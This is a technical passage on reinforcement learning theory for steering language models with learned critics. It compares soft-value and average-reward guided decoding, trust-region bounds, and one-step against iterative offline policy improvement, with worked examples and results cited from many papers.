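*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) replaced the largest distance at any state with the average distance over the old policy's states. This is more practical because an average can be measured by sampling. The paper also gives a limit on how much a single trust-region step can lose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an average KL divergence of 0.01 per decision, the formula allows a loss of up to about 1,400 times the largest average advantage of the new policy's choices at any state.

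In practice, trust-region methods work much better than these numbers imply. Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty from their theorem would make the steps very small, so they limited the average KL divergence instead. The resulting method usually produced steady improvement on simulated swimming, hopping and walking and on Atari games. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) applied the bound of Achiam and colleagues to a single improvement step from a fixed dataset. The mathematics supports penalizing divergence, but they too replaced the theoretical multiplier, using a number they tuned by testing policies in a simulator.

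### Trust regions for search in 2026

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the bound as the theoretical basis for the main reinforcement learning algorithms used to train language models, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies it to agents. In the original trust-region setting, the learner collects new data after each update, so the bound has to cover only one small step. A frozen critic that guides a frozen model has only its original data, so the bound has to cover the whole distance between the policy the critic was trained on and the policy it steers.

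The closest match to guided decoding comes from simulated robot control. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* analyzes a planner whose critic learned from a policy without search. It proves that the true improvement is at least the improvement the critic predicts on that policy's states, minus two penalties. One penalty grows with the largest KL divergence at any state between the planner's policy and the one without search, and the other grows with the critic's largest error.

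The researchers then measured the drift in an existing planner, TD-MPC2, on eight tasks. The gap between its search and its policy network stayed large and unstable throughout training. With their own method, which penalizes actions that are unusual in the data, the gap shrank toward zero after a million steps. The critic was also more accurate on actions from the other policy.

These measurements fit the theory, but another experiment in the paper suggests that the penalty is not the main reason for the better results. On a set of 80 tasks, the new method scored 75.29 without the penalty, compared with 57.1 for TD-MPC2. A very strong penalty lowered the new method's score to below 70. The new method also replaces the planner's search procedure, which evidently accounts for much of the difference from TD-MPC2.

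### Assumptions that fail for language models

The 2Hε bound requires a limit on the critic's error at every prefix. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, even ten-token prefixes are too numerous to test them all. A held-out test on base-model text measures only the average error. The trust-region theorem of Schulman and colleagues avoids the need for this limit at every prefix by assuming exact advantages, which a learned critic doesn't provide.

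The bound of Achiam and colleagues uses the average distance between the policies, but it still contains the maximum, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. In text this maximum can be close to 1. When a model is about to write the final digit of an answer, one token can decide the entire reward, and a critic that reliably corrects that digit gives the new policy a very large advantage there. The bound then applies the same maximum to every other prefix, as if the next token could affect the reward as much there.

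The published formulas also become infinite when there is no discounting (γ = 1), because they contain 1/(1 − γ) or its square. Counting decisions instead, as in the derivations above, keeps the bounds finite. But solutions to hard problems can run to many thousands of tokens, so the total variation distance per token would have to be extremely small for a guarantee to hold.

A search that keeps several partial solutions, like that of Wang and colleagues, doesn't fit the definition of a steered policy. The performance difference lemma covers it only if we treat the whole collection as the situation, and the critic would then have to estimate the collection's value. A critic that scores each partial solution separately doesn't do this, even if all its scores are exact.

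All of these results concern the reward in the formula, which may differ from what the developer wants. The two are close when a program checks the answers to math problems. When the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, a perfect critic guarantees only that the expected reward will not fall, and the people whose preferences the model learned from may still find the responses worse.

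## Which value of the base model to learn: average reward or soft value

Exact base values can still lead to the wrong choice, as with options A and B, because they measure the expected reward if the base model keeps making its usual mistakes. But the base model's rollouts contain enough information to find the best steered policy. A critic can use that information by learning the soft value, which is computed by averaging an exponential of the reward instead of the reward itself.

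### Deriving the soft value

The aim is a policy for whole responses that maximizes the expected reward minus η times the KL divergence from the base model. Start from a prefix s and treat the entire completion y as a single choice. Let w(y) be π0(y | s) · exp(r(y)/η), and let W be the sum of w(y) over all completions. For any distribution π over completions, the objective then equals

η log W − η KL(π ‖ w/W)

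This is the algebra that gave the tokenwise rule, with completions in place of tokens. The best choice is again w/W, and it achieves η log W. Since W is the base model's average of exp(r/η), the soft value is

V_η(s) = η log E[ exp(r(y)/η) ]

where the base model writes y. Adding up w over all completions that begin with a token z gives the rule for the next token:

π⋆(z | s) ∝ π0(z | s) · exp( V_η(s, z) / η )

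This is the tokenwise rule of guided decoding, with the soft value in place of the average reward. If every later token follows it at the same η, the whole response has the optimal distribution w/W. The soft value of a prefix already includes the effect of later steering, so there is no continuation error and no need to evaluate the steered policy again.

Zhou and colleagues, whose method Q♯ learns this value, credit the formula to 2018 work on planning by Piché and colleagues and to two 2024 papers on diffusion models.

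The derivation assumes that the policy chooses every part of a completion. This is true of text but not of an agent whose commands have random outcomes. If a command succeeds half the time whatever the agent does, its value is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.83 at η = 0.25. A value of 0.83 would be right for a prefix from which the base model's own choices succeed half the time, because steering can favor the successful ones, but you can't tell the two cases apart from the rewards alone.

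### Options A and B again

Option A always earns a reward of 0.6, so its soft value is 0.6 at every η. The base model reaches a reward of 1 from option B with probability 0.4 and otherwise gets 0. B's soft value rises as η falls, and it exceeds A's when η is below about 0.6. The table compares steering by exact average rewards with steering by exact soft values.

| η | Soft value of B | Probability of B (average reward) | Probability of B (soft value) | Expected reward (average reward) | Expected reward (soft value) |
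|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

Both methods could use the same rollouts. The methods hardly differ at η = 1, but at η = 0.1 average-reward steering almost never chooses B.

A soft value is the steered policy's average reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. At η = 0.25, the steered policy earns 0.97 on average after choosing B, but the soft value is 0.78 because it subtracts the penalty for raising the probability of b1 from 0.4 to 0.97. A developer who compared soft values with the rewards of steered rollouts could wrongly conclude that the critic's estimate for B was too low.

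Rohatgi and colleagues show that a policy that steers by anything other than the soft value falls short of the best objective by exactly η times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. At η = 0.25, the policy that steers by average reward has a divergence of 0.27 from the optimal one, so it falls short by about 0.07.

When η is large compared with the spread of rewards, the soft value is approximately the average reward plus its variance divided by 2η. For B at η = 1, this gives 0.4 + 0.24/2 = 0.52. The variance term is small when steering is weak, and it makes no difference when all candidates have the same variance. Average rewards are misleading when steering is strong and the candidates differ in how much their outcomes vary.

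### The dispute over average reward

In *Value Augmented Sampling*, Han and colleagues state that reweighting tokens by the base model's average reward maximizes the expected reward of whole responses while limiting the total KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues reply that this is false in general. The A/B example supports them, because average-reward steering gets less reward there than soft steering does at the same divergence.

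The objection does not refute the theorem of Mudgal and colleagues, because the theorem covers only the choice of one token, with average reward as the value of what follows. They note that this formulation is more restrictive than the whole-response problem. Average reward would be the right quantity if the critic steered only that token. They also measure their results by the divergence of whole responses, and they acknowledge that this measure favors methods that optimize it directly.

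Soft values also solve Zhou and colleagues' counterexample, in which the left branch always earns 0.1 and the base model has a 5% chance of earning 1 on the right branch. The soft value of the right branch exceeds 0.1 when η is below about 0.73, and is 0.70 at η = 0.1. As η approaches zero, soft steering always reaches the reward of 1 that average-reward steering misses.

Zhou and colleagues add that average-reward steering can move further from the base model. For a base model that goes left with probability p_L and right with probability p_R, they give limits of ln(1/p_L) for the divergence of average-reward steering and ln(1/p_R) for that of soft steering. The limit for soft steering omits the divergence from picking the successful path within the right branch, which adds ln 20, or about 3. Average-reward steering therefore has the larger divergence, and is worse on both counts, only if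 the base model goes left less than about 5% of the time.

Average-reward steering has nevertheless worked well on rewards that are not simply pass or fail. Han and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama model toward summaries that were faithful to the source, covered its main ideas, or were concise. In about 60% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred their summaries to those from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. On conciseness, PPO achieved a higher reward, but GPT-4 still preferred the steered summaries. These results are compatible with the counterexample, which depends on a large difference in risk between two options.

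### Pass-or-fail rewards need only one number

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward after a prefix is the base model's probability of success, p. The average of exp(r/η) is then

(1 − p) + p · exp(1/η) = 1 + p · (exp(1/η) − 1)

Soft steering multiplies a token's base probability by this weight, while average-reward steering uses exp(p/η). A critic trained to predict success therefore works for soft steering at any η, and the developer only has to change the formula that turns its score into a weight.

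At η = 0.1, if one token leads to success 90% of the time and another 50%, average-reward steering multiplies the odds of the better token by 55, and soft steering by only 1.8. If the rates are 1% and 0.1%, the factors are 1.09 for average-reward steering and 9.6 for soft steering. Soft steering mostly avoids prefixes from which success is very unlikely. It favors the better of two good prefixes only slightly, since later steering can still reach success from either.

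As η approaches zero, the soft weights become proportional to p, which is the rule in Yang and Klein's FUDGE. The steered model then produces responses with the same distribution as the base model's successful ones. If the base model solves a prompt a quarter of the time, the total divergence from the base model is ln 4, or about 1.4, regardless of response length. Average-reward steering has no such limit, because at low η it concentrates on the highest-scoring token at every position.

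If rewards have more than two levels, the average reward doesn't determine the soft value. A prefix that always earns 0.5 and one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability have the same average, but their soft values at η = 0.25 are 0.50 and 0.83. Zhou and colleagues handle this case by training the critic to predict a histogram of the rewards.

A soft value is still specific to one base model. *V_0* (2026) compares a model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 4 billion. The two often begin a math solution the same way, but the small model then almost always fails and the large one almost always succeeds. A critic trained on the small model would give the shared beginning a value near 0, whether it learned the average reward or the soft value.

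For methods that pick the highest-scoring block, the choice between average and soft value makes no difference on pass-or-fail tasks, because the soft value always rises with p and both therefore rank the candidates in the same order. Some continuation error remains, because the derivation assumes an exponential selection rule instead. Suppose that an exact critic picks the best of four blocks at each step. From one prefix, success depends only on the next block, which the base model gets right 45% of the time. From another, the base model must get two blocks right, each with a probability of 63%, so p is 40%. Both values rank the first prefix higher, but the search succeeds 91% of the time from the first and 96% from the second.

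### Results on math problems

Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of steering on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and on 500 high-school competition problems from MATH. A 1-billion-parameter critic guided 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The accuracy figures are percentages, based on one answer per problem.

| Model and test | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, average reward | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, average reward | KL, Q♯ |
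|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The accuracy gains over average-reward steering are small. With 500 problems, sampling noise alone is around 2 percentage points. The difference in divergence is much larger and appears in all four comparisons, as expected from the formulas for the weights.

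Q♯ also differs from earlier methods in ways unrelated to the soft value. It trains on prefixes it has steered itself, and it uses a loss suited to pass-or-fail outcomes instead of squared error. In tests on held-out training problems, changing the loss raised accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and a second round of data collection added 1.2 and 1.1. These effects are about as large as the gaps in the table, so the accuracy results are weak evidence of the soft value's own effect.

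When Zhou and colleagues lowered η further, average-reward steering moved very far from the base model, and its accuracy fell below the base model's. The critic's errors must have caused this fall, not the wrong target, because steering with exact average rewards is safe at any strength. Soft steering was more stable, probably because it reacts less to differences between prefixes that both look promising.

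Errors also limited Q♯. With exact values and η = 0.1, soft steering would raise a base model's 1% success rate on a problem to 99.5%. The actual gain on MATH was about 2 to 3 points. Exact soft steering at this η can't produce a divergence above about 6.7 on any prompt, but the measured averages on MATH were 7.14 and 8.69. An inaccurate critic is a likely reason, though the experiments also cut off improbable tokens, which may have added to the divergence. Replacing average reward with soft value removes one error from the scores, but the remaining coverage error seems to be much larger on these tasks.

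Average reward is good enough in another experiment, where a model has to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Ordinary training teaches the model to pick a first step at random and then follow that path correctly to the end, so with five paths it succeeds a fifth of the time. Steering by either average reward or soft value brought accuracy close to 100%. After the first step, the base model is almost certain either to succeed or to fail, and there are no later mistakes for steering to correct. Three standard methods that change the model's weights did not fix the random first step.

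### Borrowing continuations from an aligned model

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty et al.) uses an aligned model's continuations instead of the base model's. It sets the value of each of the aligned model's 10 most probable next tokens to the reward of a single full continuation. This requires a suitable aligned model and 10 full continuations for every token of the response.

Chakraborty and colleagues assume in their theory that the aligned model has exactly the distribution w/W at some temperature β. Fine-tuning only approximates this distribution. If the assumption held and β were the desired weight on KL divergence, sampling from the aligned model would already be optimal, and steering would be unnecessary. But they want the highest reward, however far the policy diverges from the base model. They prove that the expected reward falls short of that maximum by at most β times the KL divergence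 between the best policy and the base model. If the base model writes the best response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, this bound is 100β, which is useful only for a very small β. Their limit on divergence from the base model grows with the number of tokens. At the settings of their experiments, it exceeds 2,000 for a reward between 0 and 1 and a response of maximum length.

If the aligned model learned a reward r′ that differs from the target reward r, Chakraborty and colleagues multiply each completion's reward by a factor proportional to exp((r − r′)/β). This correction is exact on average. But if the aligned model rarely writes what the target reward favors, a few completions with huge factors dominate the estimate, so estimates from one completion per token are very unreliable.

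In the experiments, GPT-4 rated the responses at least as highly as those of controlled decoding on 65 to 67% of 300 prompts. The comparison used an approximation of controlled decoding that omitted its trained module, so it is weak evidence against average-reward critics.

*Collab* (2025), a later paper on guided decoding, repeats that the optimal action value is unavailable in practice. This is true of the highest achievable reward when there is no penalty for diverging from the base model. But the exponential rule needs the soft value, which we can estimate from base-model rollouts.

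### Why even random values can be enough

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye et al., 2025) proves that on some tasks, a policy is optimal if it always takes the action that an exact critic of a uniformly random policy scores highest. The states must form a tree of limited depth, as prefixes do, and each action must have only one possible outcome. Only the end of a response may earn a reward, which is either zero or a fixed amount.

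An action's value under the random policy is positive exactly when the action can still lead to a correct answer. If the problem has a solution, at least one first action has positive value. The greedy policy picks the action with the highest value, so a solution stays within reach. The same holds at each later step, so the last action completes a correct answer. The greedy policy therefore succeeds even if the random policy rarely does.

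This proof works for any base model that gives every token some probability, not only a uniform one. Greedy steering by exact average rewards is therefore optimal on math problems marked right or wrong. The counterexample of Zhou and colleagues doesn't apply there because it depends on a guaranteed reward of 0.1, just as the A/B example depends on A's guaranteed 0.6. With partial rewards, a positive value no longer shows that the full reward is reachable. If A's 0.6 were instead the base model's chance of reaching a reward of 1 through its own later choices, greedy steering would choose A and then earn 1.

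But greedy steering finds only one solution. He and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of three-letter strings made from A, B, C and D, of which only ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA are correct. Soft steering of a random policy at very low η would produce all four correct strings equally often and no wrong ones. He and colleagues instead sample actions in proportion to exp(Q/ρ), where Q is the value under the random policy and ρ is another temperature. They report that their practical algorithm, ROVER, finds all four strings with no failures at ρ = 1. With exact random-policy values, this rule would produce a correct string well under half the time, so ROVER evidently learns different values.

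The theorem's conditions matter outside language too. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan computed exact values for 155 deterministic environments, mostly short versions of video games. Acting greedily on the random policy's values was optimal in 104 of them. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports that the same greedy rule came close to optimal in more than half of the environments in versions where the agent's previous action sometimes repeats by chance.

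### Rare successes

An exact value may be too small to measure. If a problem has one correct answer of 10 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a random policy finds the answer with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. No feasible number of rollouts would include a success, and the probability is too small for the standard 32-bit format to represent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in the worst case, when only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the number of attempts any learning method needs grows exponentially with the sequence's length.

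ROVER therefore samples responses from the language model being trained instead of evaluating a random policy by rollouts. It uses the change in that model's log-probabilities in place of action values. The uniform policy appears only in the training target, as an average over the vocabulary. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, ROVER averaged 48.4% on seven tests, against 41.1% for the best standard method. Removing the uniform average made the responses much less varied. These are good results for a training method, but they don't test the theorem, because the learned values aren't those of a random policy.

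A pretrained base model succeeds far more often than random typing would, but rare success is still a problem. For pass-or-fail rewards, the error bound that Zhou and colleagues prove for Q♯ contains terms of order 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of success, so the guarantee weakens as p falls.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the soft value of each prompt from eight base-model responses. The estimates are used in training to judge whether a new response is better than expected. If p is 0.01, there is a 92% chance that all eight responses fail, which makes the estimate zero, whereas the true soft value at η = 0.1 is 0.54. Brantley and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating at η = 0.5, where the true value is only 0.03, and they can also drop prompts with no successes. They set η to 0.001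 for the training step, so the estimates are not the soft values of the objective they optimize. The method still reached 76.2% on 500 MATH problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 74.4% for PPO, in about half the training time.

Soft steering needs especially precise values near zero. For a prefix with p = 0.001 at η = 0.1, measuring the soft weight to within about 10% takes around 90,000 direct rollouts, while measuring the average-reward weight to the same precision takes about 10. A learned critic can share information between prefixes, but small errors can still greatly distort the soft weight. If the critic assigns a success probability of 0.01 to a prefix whose true probability is 0, average-reward steering multiplies that prefix's weight by 1.1, and soft steering multiplies it by 221.

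## One step against many in offline reinforcement learning

In the example with options A and B, a second evaluation used new rollouts to correct the critic's low score for B. Offline reinforcement learning doesn't allow new rollouts, so the learner has to estimate the new policy's values from the old policy's data.

A critic can learn from recorded data one decision at a time. Each record holds a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The critic's training target for Q̂(s, a) is r + γ Q̂(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and a′ is the next action. The critic learns the old policy's values if a′ is the action that policy actually took, but it can learn the new policy's values from the same records if a′ is the action the new policy would take. The second method is called off-policy evaluation. Its weakness is that the data may not contain a′ in state s′, in which case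 the target depends on an estimate that no record supports.

### The same algorithm with one, five and many steps

In 2021, most offline methods repeatedly evaluated and improved the policy. To test whether the repetition helped, Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran three versions of one algorithm. Each started from a critic of the behavior policy and used a KL penalty to keep the new policy close to the behavior policy. The one-step version improved the policy once, against that first critic. The multi-step version improved and re-evaluated the policy five times. The iterative version alternated tiny updates of the policy and the critic throughout training. All three made 100,000 updates to the policy.

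The data came from D4RL, a public collection of datasets from simulated control tasks. In the tasks below, simple robots called halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d have to move forward. The "medium" data came from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" data adds an expert's attempts. Scores are averages over 10 training runs, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

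| Dataset | One step | Five steps | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| halfcheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Imitating the behavior policy scored 49.8 on the hopper's medium data. Iterative improvement gained about 4 points over that, while one-step improvement gained more than 33. On the halfcheetah's random data, the iterative version scored 16.3, which is still a poor result but more than twice the one-step version's score.

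For each version, the researchers tried six strengths of the KL penalty and kept the one that did best in the simulator, which a learner with only old data can't do. The one-step version was less sensitive to the choice, while the iterative version often improved at first and then collapsed if the penalty was too weak. Without the simulator to choose the penalty, the advantage of one step on the medium data might well have been larger.

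The scores also depended on how the policy was improved. When the single step used weighted imitation instead of a KL penalty, it scored 56.7 on the hopper's medium data, hardly better than the iterative version in the table. Another one-step variant, which applied best-of-K to single actions from an imitation of the behavior policy, scored 69.7 on that dataset and 86.9 on the walker's medium data.

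### Errors that act as a false reward

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why repetition can hurt. The first is distribution shift, which corresponds to coverage error in guided decoding. The second, which they call iterative error exploitation, is a selection error that re-evaluation then spreads to other states.

To see how it spreads, suppose that the critic misses its target by a fixed amount ε(s, a), which depends on the dataset but not on the policy under evaluation. For any policy π,

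Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q̂(s′, a′) ] + ε(s, a)

where π chooses a′. The error enters the equation in the same way as the reward. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

Q̂(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) + E[ Σₜ γᵗ ε(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where Qπ is the true action value and the sum runs over everything π does from (s, a) on. The critic's score is thus the exact value of π in a world where every reward is r + ε. Repeated improvement produces a policy that is good at collecting r + ε, whether or not it collects much r.

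A small example shows why the second round can do harm even if the first did not. A robot can either take a certain reward of 1 or enter a room. In the room, it can wait, which earns nothing, or take any other action, which ends the episode without reward. Because of an error in the data, each turn of waiting appears to earn 0.2. The old policy waits 10% of the time, and γ is 0.9.

The first critic values waiting at 0.2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.22, and being in the room at 0.02. After the first improvement, the robot therefore takes the reward of 1. The new policy would also make it always wait inside the room, but this does no harm because the robot never goes there. In the second evaluation, the false reward adds up every turn, so the critic values the room at 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. Discounted by one step, entering the room is valued at 1.8, more than the reward of 1, so the second improvement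 sends the robot there to wait forever.

Re-evaluation corrected option B's score by assuming better choices later on. It carries both real and false rewards back to earlier decisions. A one-step critic accumulates errors only along the paths the behavior policy takes, where data is most plentiful and errors tend to be small.

In practice the errors differ between policies, but the argument still holds if they are strongly correlated. This is likely when every evaluation uses the same data and starts from the previous critic's weights.

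Brandfonbrener and colleagues separated the two causes by using critics that had not been used to choose the policy. They took 90 policies from various points in iterative training on the halfcheetah medium dataset and trained a new critic for each from scratch on separate data. The squared error of these critics still tended to grow with the policy's KL divergence from the behavior policy. Exploitation can't explain this, so it is evidence of distribution shift. They then compared the critics' scores with actual returns at 1,000 recorded state-action pairs. The critic used to train the policy overestimated returns, while the independent critics did not, although their squared error also grew as training went on. The upward bias therefore came from reusing the same errors. Separate data from the behavior policy removed that bias but didn't stop the loss of accuracy. The experiment covers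 a single dataset.

### One-step methods that still need restraint

*You Only Evaluate Once* (Goo and Niekum, 2021) independently reached a similar result. Its method evaluates the behavior policy once and penalizes the critic if it rates an unfamiliar action above roughly the best return expected from that state. By the paper's count, the method beat the best earlier results on five of 23 D4RL datasets and was competitive on most others. It also did badly on the random halfcheetah data, where it scored 4.5 and conservative Q-learning, an iterative method that lowers the critic's estimates for actions missing from the data, scored 35.4.

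A single evaluation was not enough without the penalty, and removing it cut Goo and Niekum's score on the hopper's medium data from 71.9 to 2.7. The unpenalized critic predicted returns accurately for recorded actions, but its predictions barely depended on the action. With data from a single policy, the state largely determines the action, so a network can predict the return from the state alone. The penalty forced the critic to distinguish between actions. A one-step method avoids off-policy evaluation, but it still has to compare actions when it improves the policy, and some of those actions are unfamiliar.

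Goo and Niekum also changed conservative Q-learning so that it evaluated only the behavior policy. Its average score across six datasets rose from 54 to 58, a small difference given that there were only three training runs and results on individual datasets varied widely. They conclude that the method's heavy pessimism had already canceled the benefit of iterating. Later theory shows that pessimistic and one-step methods can coincide under certain assumptions.

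Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in video games. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, they trained a critic on the behavior policy's next actions and acted greedily on it only at deployment. On nine Atari games with the full dataset, this method did about as well as double Q-learning, an iterative method designed to reduce overestimation. With only a small part of the data, it did considerably better. Double Q-learning's overestimation was orders of magnitude larger and grew as the dataset shrank.

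They also prove that errors can grow without limit. In a simplified version of their example, the network's structure fixes its score for state Y at 1.2 times its score for state X. The data contain an unrewarded step from X to Y and nothing about what happens after Y. With γ = 0.9, the target for X is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times X's current score. If each round fits its target, any positive score grows by 8% per round, even if the true value is zero. The data in this example include every step of the best path, so good demonstrations don't prevent the growth.

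The largest gain on Atari came from a separate penalty, which applies whenever the critic scores an action not taken in the data close to or above the recorded one, with more weight on successful episodes. The penalty helped both the one-step method and Q-learning, and the one-step method with the penalty did best. Training the critic directly on final returns, the usual approach in guided decoding, worked poorly on Atari. Atari episodes are long and noisy, so this result may not carry over to text, where critics trained on final rewards have often worked.

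Four years before He and colleagues, Gulcehre and colleagues had also proved that a single exact greedy step is optimal on certain pass-or-fail tasks. On other tasks, stopping after one step can still sacrifice little return. In one grid example, a random policy earned −9.5, one exact step earned 42.2, and the best possible policy earned 42.4.

### Multi-step values from recorded actions alone

Off-policy evaluation is risky because it scores actions that the data may lack. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to estimate the values of a better policy without ever scoring such an action during training. Their critic has two parts. Q̂ learns from the target r + γ V(s′), and V(s) is the number that minimizes the average, over the actions recorded in s, of

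| τ − 1[ Q̂(s, a) < V(s) ] | · ( Q̂(s, a) − V(s) )²

where the bracketed term is 1 if the action scores below V(s) and 0 otherwise. Actions that score above V(s) get the weight τ, and those below get 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal, V is the ordinary average, and the method learns the behavior policy's values. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the score of the best recorded action. The minimizing number is called an expectile.

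For option B in the A/B example, from which the base model succeeds with probability 0.4, setting the derivative to zero gives

V(B) = 0.4τ / ( 0.4τ + 0.6(1 − τ) )

which is 0.40 at τ = 0.5, 0.61 at τ = 0.7 and 0.86 at τ = 0.9. Above τ ≈ 0.69, B overtakes A's certain 0.6, so a single set of base-model rollouts is enough to correct the choice. Repeating the two updates carries the value of good actions back to earlier decisions.

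The soft value also corrects this choice, but it is too high when actions have random outcomes. Implicit Q-learning avoids that error because Q̂ averages over the outcomes of each action before V gives more weight to the better actions.

Kostrikov and colleagues train a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by an exponential of Q̂ − V. This is another form of the tokenwise rule, and it keeps the policy near the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still presents the method as evidence that offline learning can improve a policy without maximizing over unsupported actions.

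Kostrikov and colleagues compared implicit Q-learning with one-step improvement in a small U-shaped maze. The dataset contained one perfect path to the goal and 99 random walks, and a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random square. The one-step critic's values fell almost to zero away from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. Implicit Q-learning with τ = 0.95 learned values close to the optimal ones.

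Discounting explains much of the fading. If the goal gives a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9, a square ten moves away has a value of about 3.5 under a policy that walks straight there. Under a policy that wanders for 100 moves before reaching the goal, its value is about 0.0003. A learned critic's errors can easily exceed values this small, as on Kakade and Langford's line of 50 positions.

On larger tasks the outcome depended heavily on the dataset. Over nine D4RL locomotion datasets, one-step improvement averaged 76.1 and implicit Q-learning averaged 76.9. Over the six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot has to navigate a maze, one-step improvement averaged 20.9 and implicit Q-learning averaged 63.0. In the largest mazes the one-step method never reached the goal. Few or none of the recorded paths there run from start to goal, so the learner has to join parts of different paths, which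 researchers call stitching.

### Splitting one improvement into several

Methods that re-evaluate and methods that don't both have to decide how far to move the policy. In September 2026, Choi, Cho and Hong tested in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* whether several small moves work better than one large move. They started from TD3+BC, which trains a policy to maximize the critic's score minus a penalty for squared distance from the recorded actions. A larger step size means a weaker penalty. In their multi-step version, the first policy stays near the recorded actions, the second stays near the first, and so on. Only the last policy is used to act. They call this change of reference point re-centering.

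With four stages, each uses a quarter of the total step size. The table gives mean scores on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, with four training runs for each setting.

| Total step size | One stage | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

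At intermediate sizes, four stages scored almost twice as high as one. But this does not show that re-evaluation helps, because all the stages optimize the policy against the same critic, without re-evaluating it between stages. TD3+BC re-evaluates its policy throughout training, even with one stage.

Re-centering, which keeps each policy near its immediate predecessor, does not explain the gain either. Choi and colleagues ran a matched four-stage control that kept the second, third and fourth policies near the first one instead. Re-centering scored 0.73 points lower than this control on average, with a 95% interval from −10.6 to 8.1. Its effect ranged from a gain of 24.9 points on one hopper dataset to a loss of 32.8 on one halfcheetah dataset.

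A likelier explanation is that the critic's training changes. The first policy supplies the next actions for the critic's targets, and with four stages it takes only a quarter of the total step. At a total step size of 4, for example, the critic evaluates a policy with step size 1 instead of 4, so its targets involve fewer unfamiliar actions. In the intermediate range, this first policy alone scored 70.4, which accounts for about 28 of the 38 points between one stage and four. The later stages added 9.1 points (interval −5.4 to 23.6), and at total step sizes from 12 to 20 they added nothing on average.

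Much of the table therefore compares a critic trained on small steps with one trained on large steps. When Choi and colleagues chose the best total step size for each method on two of the robots and tested it on the third, the gap shrank to 3.6 points (78.4 against 74.8). Four stages did better on the hopper and slightly better on the walker, but worse on the halfcheetah. The clearest practical benefit of using four stages is that a badly chosen step size hurts performance less.

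Implicit Q-learning allows a cleaner test because its critic doesn't depend on the policy, so extra stages can't change the targets. More stages helped on one hopper dataset, but on expert data for the hopper and halfcheetah, a single stage did well and performance collapsed with more. With a different rule for improving the policy, more stages raised the average at intermediate step sizes.

In guided decoding with a frozen critic, four tokenwise steps of strength λ/4 give the same result as a single step of strength λ. Each smaller step starts from the result of the last and multiplies the probability by exp(λV/4), so the four together multiply the base probability by exp(λV). Splitting the step can change the outcome only if someone updates the critic between steps or if the rule is not exactly exponential.

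### Which data favor one step

Brandfonbrener and colleagues reversed their own result by changing only the data. They used a 15-by-15 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner and noisy, mostly bad rewards along two walls. When the behavior policy mixed random moves with 20% optimal ones, a single improvement step did best, because later steps moved the policy toward squares that had looked good by chance. When the 20% were instead the worst moves, which led toward the walls, several steps did much better. The data now included many visits to the noisy squares, which made their estimated rewards more accurate. And since the behavior policy seldom reached the good corner, its values provided little information about how to get there.

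They also mixed random and medium data for the halfcheetah in seven proportions. The one-step version overtook the iterative version once the mix included a small share of medium trajectories. Iteration did better on random data alone, so wide coverage gave it an advantage mainly when the behavior policy performed poorly.

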